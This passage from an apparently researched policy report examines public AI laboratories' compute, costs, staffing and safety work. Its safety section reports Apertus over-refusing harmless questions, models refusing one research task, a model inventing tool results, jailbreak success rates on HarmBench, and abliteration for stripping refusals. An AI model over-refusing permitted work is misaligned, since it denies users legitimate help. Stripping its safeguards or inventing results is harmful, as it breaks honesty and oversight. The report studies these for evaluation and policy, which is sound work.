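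Some of the shortfall came from deliberate choices. The Swiss universities left out text from websites that had opted out of AI training, and about 40% of their text was in languages other than English. A model trained that way will know less about the mostly English facts that these tests cover. A public laboratory following the same rules would have the same handicap at the frontier, though careful work on the data can reduce it. Tilde, a Latvian company, found that better selection and ordering of text substantially improved its model in smaller European languages without more parameters or more training (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*).

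Marin's 32-billion-parameter model did better against Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, beating it on 24 of 42 tests of base models, according to the Google Open Source Blog. That is close to a tie, because if the two models were equally good and the tests independent, Marin's would win at least 24 about a fifth of the time. A tie is still a good result for a team with one full-time employee that used about half as much compute as Google.

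Feuer's team also tried to adjust benchmark results for compute. On the adjusted ranking, Snowball came first among its peers with an average rank of 5.18, though its lead over the second-best model wasn't statistically significant. Feuer says the science behind such adjustments is immature, and the choice of adjustment could easily change the order.

These comparisons suggest that public teams do roughly as well as companies at pre-training, or only slightly worse, when they have the same compute. The comparisons probably overstate how well the public teams do, because the teams or their partners ran most of the tests, and groups that trained a bad model had less reason to publish it. The tests also mostly cover base models, while companies have their biggest advantage in post-training.

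### Money and methods

More chips for the final training run would not have been enough to make Apertus competitive. It used about two-thirds as much training compute as DeepSeek V4 Pro, a far stronger model. The rest of the gap must come from architecture, data, post-training and the eight months of progress between the two models.

Marin's record shows how quickly a public team can improve its methods. Feuer reports that Snowball's base model, trained with a tenth of the compute, beats Marin's 32-billion-parameter model from about a year earlier on the tests used at the older model's launch. Much of the gain came from switching to a mixture of experts, which company laboratories had already done, so Marin was partly catching up on known methods.

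Companies have been finding bigger savings in compute. Magic, an American startup that also has fewer than 100,000 chips, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. It says a second model, which cost about $4 million, beat every open base model Magic tested. Both comparisons measured how well the models predicted unseen code, research papers and mathematical reasoning, which is weak evidence of how they would perform as assistants. Marin 535B's training run used about 13 times as much compute as Magic's $500,000 run.

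Magic's result suggests that a team can achieve a lot with a few million dollars and the right recipe. That would be better news for public AI if Magic had published its recipe. A public team that relies on published methods will keep paying more than companies for the same result. A government that wants to fix this would need to buy chips, fund years of experiments, and keep the people who can interpret them.

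### The public share of computing power

Governments and universities used to own most of the world's large AI computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies' share of computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Its data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Governments usually announce their machines and companies often don't, so the true public share was probably well below 20%.

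It has probably fallen further since. According to Bogaart and colleagues, new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, so it grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If total capacity grows at that rate, a government that buys nothing for a year loses about 60% of its share. Bogaart and colleagues also find that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

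Rich countries other than the United States have little computing power to pool. Abecassis and colleagues count the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. JUPITER has 24,000 chips, each about as powerful as an H100, so this one public machine would account for roughly 30% of the six countries' total.

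*CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, made a similar comparison in 2024. The eight supercomputers that European countries had bought together through EuroHPC contained about 32,000 AI chips, while Microsoft was aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. Many of the European chips were also older, so the paper put the real difference at around a hundredfold. JUPITER has since raised the EuroHPC total by three-quarters, but Microsoft has expanded too.

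### What a public frontier developer would cost

Estimates differ mainly because they include different things. Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of the most expensive training run and of the largest cluster in each year:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

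Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a frontier model needn't cost this much. A run of 10²⁶ operations at Apertus's speed takes about 93 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

93 million × $2 ≈ $185 million

That is about a sixth of the projection for 2026. The projection could still be right, because it describes the biggest spender and Anthropic may be the most efficient developer. A public laboratory would need to match the best model, regardless of what the biggest spender pays. EFAI's initial billion euros could pay for several runs of this size, but it would also have to cover salaries, data, failed experiments and post-training compute, and EFAI would be starting without Anthropic's methods.

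The highest estimate comes from Juijn and colleagues, who propose spending €30–35 billion over three years on a European laboratory, mostly for computing. That would buy a cluster as large as the leading one projected for 2028, with some money left to run it. They expected companies to train models with 10,000 to 100,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by 2028–2030. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much as GPT-4, so reaching even the lower figure by the end of 2028 would require the fivefold annual growth in compute to continue. If better algorithms keep taking the place of more compute, as McCandlish thinks they have lately, the laboratory could be competitive for less money.

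The blueprint mentions more than €20 billion in EU commitments and five planned "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each. One of these could do a run of 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks, even at Apertus's speed per chip. Europe could therefore plausibly have enough hardware for a frontier run within a few years, if it let one team use most of a site that companies and researchers also want.

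### Whether following is enough

A government could aim to stay a year or two behind the frontier. Whether that is good enough depends on what the model is for. Dial draws two curves for how a model's value depends on its quality. A model meant to approach the frontier loses a little value with each drop in quality, while one meant to be users' first choice is worth little unless it matches the best model available. Dial puts Marin in the first group.

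Models behind the frontier can also serve many public purposes. A ministry that translates letters or summarizes planning applications can use last year's model. Researchers who study how training data affect a model need full access to it more than they need top performance. A country that trains its own model, even one behind the frontier, keeps a team that knows how to do it. Following the frontier also costs less, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, as Snowball's tenfold saving shows. Even Abecassis and colleagues, who want a public laboratory at the frontier, concede that following may be adequate for many commercial uses.

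They nevertheless think following the frontier is a bad long-term strategy. Companies at the frontier earn money that pays for their next model, while a follower needs subsidies for as long as it follows. The follower's economy also loses out every year by using weaker tools. Licenses are another worry, since Meta's, for example, has prohibited most military uses. That objection applies much less to models from several Chinese developers, who release weights under terms that allow almost anything. Nobody can take back a copy that a government has already downloaded.

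Their strongest argument is that security agencies may stop companies from releasing the next model, and have growing reason to. Bogaart and colleagues report a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to write working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. If governments responded by stopping such releases, a country that relied on downloads would get no new models. A country with its own training team could carry on, but it would suffer too, because public teams learn from the open models and papers that companies publish. Part of the case for a national model that trails the frontier is therefore that it provides insurance against a halt in releases, at a fairly low cost if the team stays small.

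The same test shows that following the frontier fails in software security. A defender whose model is 15 months behind freely downloadable models is at a disadvantage against any attacker who can download one. Open-source maintainers who need help with thousands of flaws discovered by AI would also gain little from a public model that misses most of them.

The gap in ability may also grow even if the lag in months stays constant. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger. At the recent pace of 1.6 points a month on Epoch's index, a 21-month lag already amounts to about 34 points. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, is 20 points.

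A lag would hurt Sanders and Schneier's public option most, because companies won't cut prices or change their behavior to compete with a model weaker than several free ones. A government could create more competitive pressure, sooner and for less money, by running the best open-weight model on public computers and offering it at cost.

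## Pay, hiring and retention in public AI teams

To close the gap, a public laboratory would need people who can find better training methods, and most of them work for companies that pay several times what governments do. But pay explains only part of the difficulty. Britain has hired more than 100 technical specialists for its AI Security Institute at capped salaries, while some of the richest technology companies have struggled to build or keep a leading AI team.

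### Lockwood's three conditions

The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood considers staffing the biggest obstacle to public AI. Sitaraman and Pascal hoped that government could hire "a more affordable mission-driven staff," but Lockwood replied in October 2024 that no such people exist in AI. He thinks government would have to combine total pay that competes with what companies offer, a clear and compelling mission, and a workplace that supports its best performers. Until it does, he argues, experts will keep leaving for the private sector, including any whom government has trained itself.

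On this argument, a bigger salary alone wouldn't be enough, because ambitious people also dislike how government works. Agencies decide by consensus, so they move at the pace of the slowest participant. People who do poor work can be left with no important duties but keep their salaries for life, which demoralizes everyone else. Pay is still a problem, because top specialists would have to earn more than the US president's $400,000 salary, and someone would have to justify that to taxpayers. Funding can also stop altogether. Once, when Congress failed to pass a budget, Lockwood kept getting paid only because he worked for a contractor.

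This is one person's testimony, and he gives no figures. He says he is neither an AI expert nor a policy specialist and knows little about government outside the science agencies. Several of his complaints, including the one about the budget shutdown he experienced, are about the civil service and apply less to a university, a nonprofit or a contractor-run laboratory.

### The 100 most-cited researchers

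Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful. They think a multinational laboratory could "call home" many leading researchers, because 87 of the 100 most-cited come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. To attract these researchers, they recommend substantial salaries, an inspiring project and managers who can decide quickly, which is close to Lockwood's list. The two sides mainly disagree about whether governments can provide these things.

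The figure of 87 is weak evidence that they can. It comes from Google Scholar, where researchers label their own profiles, and covers the 100 most-cited people with the label "machine learning" in October 2025. It counts ties to any third country, including those unlikely to join, such as Russia and Iran. The memo doesn't separate researchers who already work in a potential member country from those who would have to move there.

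Citations also don't measure skill at running large training jobs. They build up over decades, so they favor senior professors and the inventors of popular methods. Engineers who do this work at companies publish little. The Microsoft engineer who wrote BLOOM's number-format software and the Swiss staff who traced the crashes during the Apertus run would not need many citations to be valuable.

A researcher's birthplace also doesn't show that they are willing to return. Many have families, homes and company shares in California. A survey of the 87, or a count of how many accepted earlier offers to come back, would be much better evidence. But a laboratory wouldn't need most of them. If a tenth came, it would gain about nine people, nearly as many as Marin's full-time staff.

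### Where new AI doctorates go

New graduates are a larger pool, and more of them are choosing universities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the first jobs of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada:

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 362 | 442 |

Industry's share fell from 77% to 65%, and academia took 66 of the 80 additional graduates. This helps university projects such as Apertus much more than government agencies, which hired only 2% of the 2024 group. But many academic jobs for new PhDs are temporary, and the survey doesn't show how many graduates later leave for companies.

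The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that many top industry researchers have sought university posts, despite drastically lower pay, because they want more freedom in their research. It gives no numbers, so the group may be small.

### Public pay ceilings and company offers

In December 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, advertised jobs at the government's AI testing center for up to $195,200. The British institute pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists says companies frequently pay new PhDs twice the federal ceiling and senior researchers at least five times that ceiling. Based on the advertised maximum, that would be about $390,000 for a new PhD and $980,000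 or more for a senior researcher.

No public body will match the largest pay offers, but very few researchers receive them. In 2025 Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had worked at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, a package worth about $250 million over four years, according to the New York Times.

A government that can afford a frontier cluster can also afford ordinary senior salaries. A hundred researchers at $980,000 each would cost $98 million a year, about 3.5% of the $2.8 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading training run of 2027. The same team would use about half of EFAI's initial billion euros in five years. Civil service rules and public opinion may be bigger obstacles than the cost.

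A government can avoid its pay and hiring rules by having a contractor run the laboratory, as at Oak Ridge. The Federation of American Scientists proposes this for a new National AI Laboratory, which would mostly test models and support standards. Recent laboratories of this type took about 18 months to set up, which is a long time in AI.

Nonprofits can also pay well. In 2016, when OpenAI was purely a nonprofit, it paid its top researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million. But in 2019 it created a profit-making arm, partly to raise billions of dollars for computing and offer employees a share in its success. The nonprofit that came closest to the frontier thus decided that donations weren't enough, which is good reason to doubt that a charity could get there.

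### The British and American institutes

The British AI Security Institute shows that government can hire good people below market pay. DSIT, the British technology department, says the institute has grown to over 100 technical staff. The institute says its leaders have come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. The Star reports that many employees turned down packages worth millions of dollars for what some call a "tour of duty." The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his shares in Anthropic before they rose enormously in value.

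Its American counterpart, long known as CAISI, has a similar pay ceiling but less than a third of the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Most of this difference is probably due to funding, since the British institute has almost six times as much. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at $15 million and the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000. At that rate, the whole budget would pay for about 43 technical employees and leave nothing for computing. CAISI's staff are strong, though, and include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

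Keeping people has been harder, for reasons that have little to do with pay. In February 2025 Fortune (2025) described reports that the government was about to fire as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 employees at NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The center's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that month and later joined Anthropic. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, it had realized that Burns used to work for Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that the next director, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. By November the center still had no permanent leader and had lost other staff, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

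Burns's removal is especially discouraging for public frontier AI. Almost everyone who has trained a frontier model has worked for a frontier company, so a government that distrusts people from those companies can't hire staff with the experience it needs.

The British success may not carry over to a laboratory that builds models. Testing is unusual work because it gives staff access to models from several competing companies and a direct line to the prime minister's office. In April 2026 the institute was the only non-American government body allowed to test Anthropic's Mythos. A public laboratory training its own model would offer much the same work as a company, for less money and probably with fewer chips. Short tours of duty would also suit it badly, since Marin and the Swiss team both improved by keeping what they had learned from earlier runs.

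### Team sizes and departures

A small team can complete a large pre-training run, as Marin's ten full-time staff and the small group that trained BLOOM did. Many of the people who worked on Apertus also had other duties. The 2024 paper on the first OLMo model lists 43 authors, some of them at universities, while Meta's paper on Llama 3 credits more than 500 people. Author lists include people who helped only briefly, but the gap suggests that Meta used many times more labor, much of it on data, post-training and safety.

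Small teams are cheap, but each departure removes a large share of their experience. Three researchers who had helped train Abu Dhabi's Falcon models founded a startup, Adaptive ML, in 2023. No one has published turnover rates that would allow a fair comparison between public and company AI teams, so cases like this don't show whether public teams lose people faster.

Working in the open reduces the damage when staff leave. A new engineer can find out why the team made a decision even if the person who made it has left. Open Athena provides a tool for asking questions about Marin's public code, experiments and logs. Companies keep their records internal, and a government laboratory that kept its methods secret would lose this advantage over them.

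### Companies with plenty of money

Meta is the clearest example of a rich company that couldn't reach the frontier by spending. Abecassis and colleagues think it struggled partly because it had too few leading researchers. After Llama 4 disappointed users in 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new AI laboratory, and began making offers like Deitke's. In November 2026, none of the top three models on Epoch AI's index came from Meta.

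Apple lost the head of its main AI model team to Meta in July 2025. Six months later it agreed to base the next version of Siri on Google's Gemini. Apple had also spent much less on AI computing than its rivals, so staffing wasn't its only problem. xAI had plenty of chips and carried out the largest known training run, but half of its 12 founders had left by February 2026.

These companies had no civil service pay scales or public procurement rules, so public ownership can't explain their difficulties. Their trouble also weakens the idea that a government could solve its staffing problem by raising pay. A public laboratory would still be worse off than Meta, because it would have to recruit from the same small group of people and would have less to offer them.

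### What AI agents change

AI agents can now do much of the work for which a laboratory once needed more engineers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether agents can also choose which experiments to run. In eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data, a model or a human expert proposed experiments, and the same coding agent wrote the code and ran them on a single chip. If an expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a given score and a model needs 10 to reach the same score, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

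Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 against the best human attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, including the chip, while the experts' runs cost $9,123, mostly for salaries. A public laboratory can buy this help at the same price as anyone else, so agents should reduce the number of people it needs for routine research.

But the benchmark covers only part of a researcher's job. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models the problem and, in the main test, a reliable score to improve. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did the human experts' submissions, so the short tasks may have left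 little room for invention.

Other tests suggest that models are worse at deciding what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that researchers later published. The agents often picked similar problems but much less often proposed similar ways of solving them. Both tests score models on agreement with humans, so they would penalize a model with better ideas than the researchers.

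For now, AI agents are therefore a better substitute for junior researchers, whom universities already have, than for the senior people public bodies find hardest to hire. But if agents let 20 senior people direct work that once required 100, a laboratory could pay each of them more without a larger budget.

Agents might also widen the gap, because companies can use their best models before anyone else. The multiplier of the leading models in TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so a company with a three-month head start would have agents twice as efficient. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly 4 to 11 months on the earlier estimate, so a public laboratory limited to them would compete with agents 2.5 to 13 times as efficient as its own. The quality of the agents' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, and by that measure the same lag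 would put the laboratory's agents behind by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7.

Renting a company's best agents would avoid most of this lag but leave the laboratory dependent on a competitor. Companies' terms of use generally forbid customers to use the models' outputs to develop competing models. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of the eight research tasks. Governments can also restrict access. Transformer reports that in 2026 the United States used export controls to block Mythos and Fable for a time. A European laboratory that had replaced half its researchers with Claude would have suddenly lost the use of those agents.

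## Safety work in publicly built models

Public laboratories struggle to hire the specialists who would also have to find out how people could misuse a frontier model and prevent the worst misuse. Existing public projects have taken unusual care over data rights, and they publish most of what an outsider would need to check their work. They have done much less to test for dangerous abilities or monitor how people use their models. The Apertus team has a good reason for part of this gap because its model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon.

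### What a frontier developer does

Before releasing a model, a frontier developer tests whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into computers. The developer also trains the model to refuse harmful requests, then has people try to get around that training. After release, the developer monitors how the model is used. It also needs a procedure for someone to receive incident reports, decide whether to change or withdraw the model, and tell the people affected.

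Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a reasonable standard for the scope of safety work. It is more than 200 pages long, according to the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has additional classifiers, separate programs that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

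Cards for other recent Claude models describe a range of tests. Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 includes a virology test to which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety contributed. For Opus 5, Anthropic tested single harmful requests, longer conversations, questions about elections and how often the model refused harmless requests. It found that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions on the company's website than without them. Anthropic also runs an automated search for misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users or helping them misuse the model, and rated the level in Mythos 5 as low. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes monitoring that includes 30-day data retention and a system that sends risky biology questions to an older model.

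Anthropic chooses most of the tests in its system cards and writes up the results, and outsiders can't repeat the tests that require the model's weights, so even a long system card doesn't prove that a model is safe.

### BLOOM's data governance and license

BigScience finished BLOOM in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when few developers trained models to refuse requests. Its volunteers put most of their effort into the training text. Speakers of many of the model's languages helped choose the sources, and a working group designed a system for organizations in different countries to host the data under agreements with its owners. The safety tests in the BLOOM paper are mainly checks for social stereotypes in English and French.

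BigScience tried to prevent misuse through a new kind of contract, the Responsible AI License. It allows anyone to download BLOOM but forbids 13 kinds of use, including medical advice, impersonation, and predictions about individuals for police or asylum decisions. Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a modified version must impose the same restrictions. These terms probably deter law-abiding companies, but BigScience can't see who is running a copy, and criminals have little reason to comply. The license also bans some uses that might be beneficial, such as a carefully tested medical assistant.

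### Apertus's training data

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI crawlers to stay away, but many added that instruction only after crawlers had copied their pages. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe applying these instructions retroactively. In January 2025 they collected the robots.txt files of up to a million English and a million non-English sites, then removed text from sites that blocked AI crawlers, going back as far as 2013. This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of their non-English tokens. If they couldn't find a site's file, they treated its text as usable.

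The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, though its rules didn't cover names or street addresses. In nine languages, it removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic. The training text covers 1,811 languages, so most had no such filter.

The Apertus team used a method called the Goldfish objective to stop the model from reciting its training text. The model is not trained to predict certain tokens, which the training software selects with a formula based on the 50 tokens before each one. If the model starts to recite a passage, it should soon reach one of these tokens and diverge from the original. The software skipped about 0.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens, or one in 50, which is about ten in a 500-token passage.

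Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested this by planting passages from old books in the training text, some of them 128 times. They gave the finished model the start of each passage and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the original. The average score was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for passages the model had never seen. Only 22 of the 10,672 planted passages scored 0.7 or more, and all 22 came from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. These works appear across the web in slightly different layouts. A single extra line break changes the formula's result, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens it skipped in another. The same problem would presumably affect copyrighted text that many websites repeat, such as song lyrics.

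Other researchers can rerun this experiment because the passages and the model are public. Maintenance has been less thorough. Swiss AI's model card for *Apertus* 1.0 advises users to download, every six months, a filter that removes personal data after deletion requests, but the filter doesn't exist yet.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

Apertus 1.5 had more safety training than its predecessor. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples in the first stage of post-training teach refusals. Most of the model's caution came from a later stage that trained it to prefer some answers over others. The team then trained the 8-billion-parameter version to follow the Apertus charter, a published statement of the project's values. The team considers this last stage the most direct source of safe behavior but did not apply it to the 70-billion-parameter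 version, which still scored higher than the smaller model on following the charter.

HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests, 320 of which are text requests for testing. The Swiss team tried each one directly and also inside jailbreaks, which are prompts that people have written to trick models into answering. The smaller Apertus 1.5 complied with 1.3% of the direct requests, or about 4 of the 320, but with 31.5% of the jailbreaks. The jailbreaks count five times as much in the combined score:

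(1.3 + 5 × 31.5) / 6 ≈ 26.5%

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, so lower is better. The figures for Apertus 1.5 come from Xu and colleagues, and the rest come from Hernández-Cano and colleagues.

| Model | Developer | Direct requests | Jailbreaks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | Stanford-led project | 5.6% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | European universities | 5.3% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
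| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | 11.6% | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 9.7% | 25.1% | 22.5% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Swiss universities | 1.3% | 31.5% | 26.5% |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | Swiss universities | 10.3% | 36.2% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 24.7% | 41.6% | 38.8% |
| Teuken 7B | German research consortium | 53.3% | 43.7% | 45.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 29.1% | 53.5% | 49.4% |

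Public models don't do systematically worse than companies' open-weight models here. Marin and EuroLLM beat every open-weight company model in the Swiss comparison, while Teuken did nearly as badly as Gemma. Some of Apertus's weakness is deliberate, since Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose to leave protection against jailbreaks to whoever runs the model. Newer company models set a higher standard, though. Xu and colleagues measured a combined rate of 1.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B. HarmBench dates from 2024, so a good score is little evidence that a model would resist a skilled attacker using new methods.

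Apertus 1.5 also refuses too much. Xu and colleagues tested it on questions that look harmful but are mostly harmless. The smaller model refused 3.6% of them after the first stage of post-training and 81.5% by the end, while the larger model's rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of these questions do deserve a refusal, so the increase is more informative than the final rate. But the smaller model now refuses many harmless questions and still answers nearly a third of the jailbreaks.

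The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tests both whether its models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones. In *Tulu 3* (2024), its earlier work on post-training, the safety score averages several tests, two of which also check that the model answers harmless requests. For *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 used 300 prompts that combine a well-known jailbreak with requests adapted from HarmBench, and a classifier judged the answers. One model in Ai2's comparison resisted all 300 but answered only 5.7% of the harmless prompts in another jailbreak test, which would make it a poor assistant. In the Swiss team's tests, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had a combined HarmBench rate of 21%.

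OpenEuroLLM has released Prelude 9B as a base model with no safety training. In its announcement, *Prelude 9B*, the consortium warns that the model has no refusal behavior and that nobody should deploy it as a chatbot without further training and safeguards. It planned to release a post-trained version within weeks. Developers often publish base models without safety training. One with 9 billion parameters adds little risk when stronger models are freely available, but the consortium can't make anyone follow its advice.

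### Testing Apertus without its safeguards

Refusal scores are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with a model's weights. In 2024, researchers found that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Deleting that direction, a technique called abliteration, makes the model stop refusing but leaves most of its abilities intact. Xu and colleagues therefore abliterate every version of Apertus they might release and test what it can do without its safeguards. A version may be withheld if the tests reveal a serious enough risk.

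They also gave outside evaluators access. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, a security company, tested hacking ability. Spiez Laboratory, which belongs to the Swiss civil protection office, tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The defense department's Cyber-Defence Campus looked at overall risk. Public projects may have an advantage in getting government weapons experts to work with them.

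In the team's own tests, the abliterated models produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons, but none contained enough information to build a weapon at home or went beyond what is on the web. Orange Cyberdefense found Apertus of limited use to attackers and well behind other common open-weight models. The team tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The models refused weapons requests less often in Serbian, the only one of these with relatively little training data, and didn't consistently warn about harmful health advice in that language. This is worrying because the project's main selling point is its range of languages.

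The weapons tests covered only what a moderately skilled person could do at home. They left out making biological and nuclear weapons because such a person couldn't get the equipment or materials. Xu and colleagues write that these tests are important for frontier models but "not a primary concern" for a medium-sized one. They did use WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. The larger Apertus 1.5 got 56.7% right, compared with 25% for guessing and 57.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone has been able to download since 2024.

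Although the project is devoted to openness, the team also keeps its manual test criteria private because they could help an attacker. It does offer the review on request.

### Weak models or too little capacity

The documents mostly confirm that public projects are strongest on data rights and transparency. BLOOM and Apertus both show this, and Ai2 and OpenEuroLLM also publish their data and code. The claim that public projects neglect dangerous abilities is less fair to Apertus, whose tests of abliteration (removing a model's refusals) address the right question for an open model. But its safety chapter and related appendices take up about seven of the report's more than 130 pages, and they don't cover deception or what the model might do as an agent.

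Xu and colleagues attribute much of this to the model's limits, writing that the main defense against misuse of Apertus is its lack of ability rather than its training to refuse. Imanol Schlag, who co-leads the project, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* announcement that it "is not about competing with frontier models." A university would have little reason to spend millions testing whether such a model could design a virus when stronger models are already free.

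A weak model can still give a suicidal user terrible advice or falsely accuse someone of a crime. The team tested for false claims about private individuals, but it only partly tested how the model handles self-harm, and it didn't report its manual tests because it couldn't vouch for their validity. It also ran out of time to add a benchmark on users' emotional attachment to AI, and it didn't specifically test legal, financial or electoral advice. These gaps seem to result from a shortage of staff and time, since the model's weakness doesn't justify them.

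Monitoring is limited mainly because the weights are public, and a developer can't see how a model is used on other people's computers. People who download Apertus 1.5 must accept a use policy, which also lets the Swiss team send them updates, and users can report bad outputs on a public site. But the model's Apache 2.0 license lets people pass on copies freely, so later recipients may never see the policy. The Swiss supercomputing center has launched its own Apertus service for Swiss academics, which it could monitor, but EPFL's announcement mentions no plan to do so.

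### Arguments for and against publishing weights

The strongest argument for openness is that outsiders can find and repair faults that the developer missed. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, had traced unwanted behavior in a model to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that kept the model's broader improvements. It could do this only because Ai2 had published the post-training data and code as well as the weights. With a closed model, the public has to trust the company's account of the fault and the repair.

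Openness matters even more when a government runs the model. Critics such as Nighohossian worry that whoever is in power will decide which views a public model expresses. The Apertus charter and training recipe let citizens see which values the developers chose, and anyone who disagrees can retrain the model.

Open data doesn't always reveal why a model behaves as it does. Apertus 1.5 sometimes wrongly names another organization as its developer. The team searched its post-training data and found nothing that would teach the model this, so it can only guess at the cause. Some outside scrutiny also doesn't require a public release. A month before the launch, 15 organizations tested early copies, and one of them, OnPrem.ai, found that a faulty setting let the model invent the results of a tool it was supposed to be using. A laboratory could get the same help by sharing weights with a few trusted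 organizations under contract.

One argument against publishing weights is that developers can't recall them. Another is that abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, takes little skill or money, so developers have to assume somebody will do it within days.

Developers may be able to reduce this risk by removing dangerous material from the training data. In 2025, researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute did this with text related to biological weapons. The resulting model resisted up to 300 million tokens of additional training meant to teach it the material. But the model had only about 7 billion parameters, and it could still use dangerous information in the prompt. The toxicity filter for Apertus targets abuse and prejudice, so it wouldn't provide this protection.

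At present, the arguments for publishing public models are stronger than the arguments against, because publication helps research and attackers have better models to choose from. The Swiss team compares its models with other available ones when deciding whether to release them. It accepted the remaining problems with health advice and false claims about people partly because other widely used open models did worse.

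That reasoning would fail if a public model reached the frontier, because no stronger free model would exist. The safeguards would also have to change. Anthropic's classifiers work because Fable runs on servers the company controls. If a public laboratory released the weights with similar classifiers, users could run the model without them. The laboratory would have to keep the weights on its own servers at first and take on the monitoring and incident response that public projects have so far mostly left to others.

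A public frontier laboratory could still publish its charter, its test results and much of its data recipe, and give outside researchers supervised access. It could also release the weights once companies had published equally capable open models. The earlier estimate of how far open models trail closed ones suggests this might take 4 to 11 months. Releasing the weights would then add little risk, but this rule would let the least cautious company set the timetable, and the laboratory would have to protect the weights from theft in the meantime. BLOOM, Apertus, OLMo and Prelude offer no experience of protecting weights, because their developers released them.

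## How public bodies test AI and run hazardous systems

The makers of public models have had little reason to guard weights or look for serious dangers, but other public bodies do both. The British and US governments employ specialists who test companies' frontier models, often before release. Governments have also run spacecraft, nuclear reactors and weapons laboratories for decades. Some have extremely low failure rates, and official inquiries have examined the failures of others in detail.

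### What the testing institutes do

Companies give Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) early access to their models, sometimes with safeguards switched off. Its staff measure how much a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. They also try to defeat the model's safeguards and check whether it does what its users intended when it works alone. By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models.

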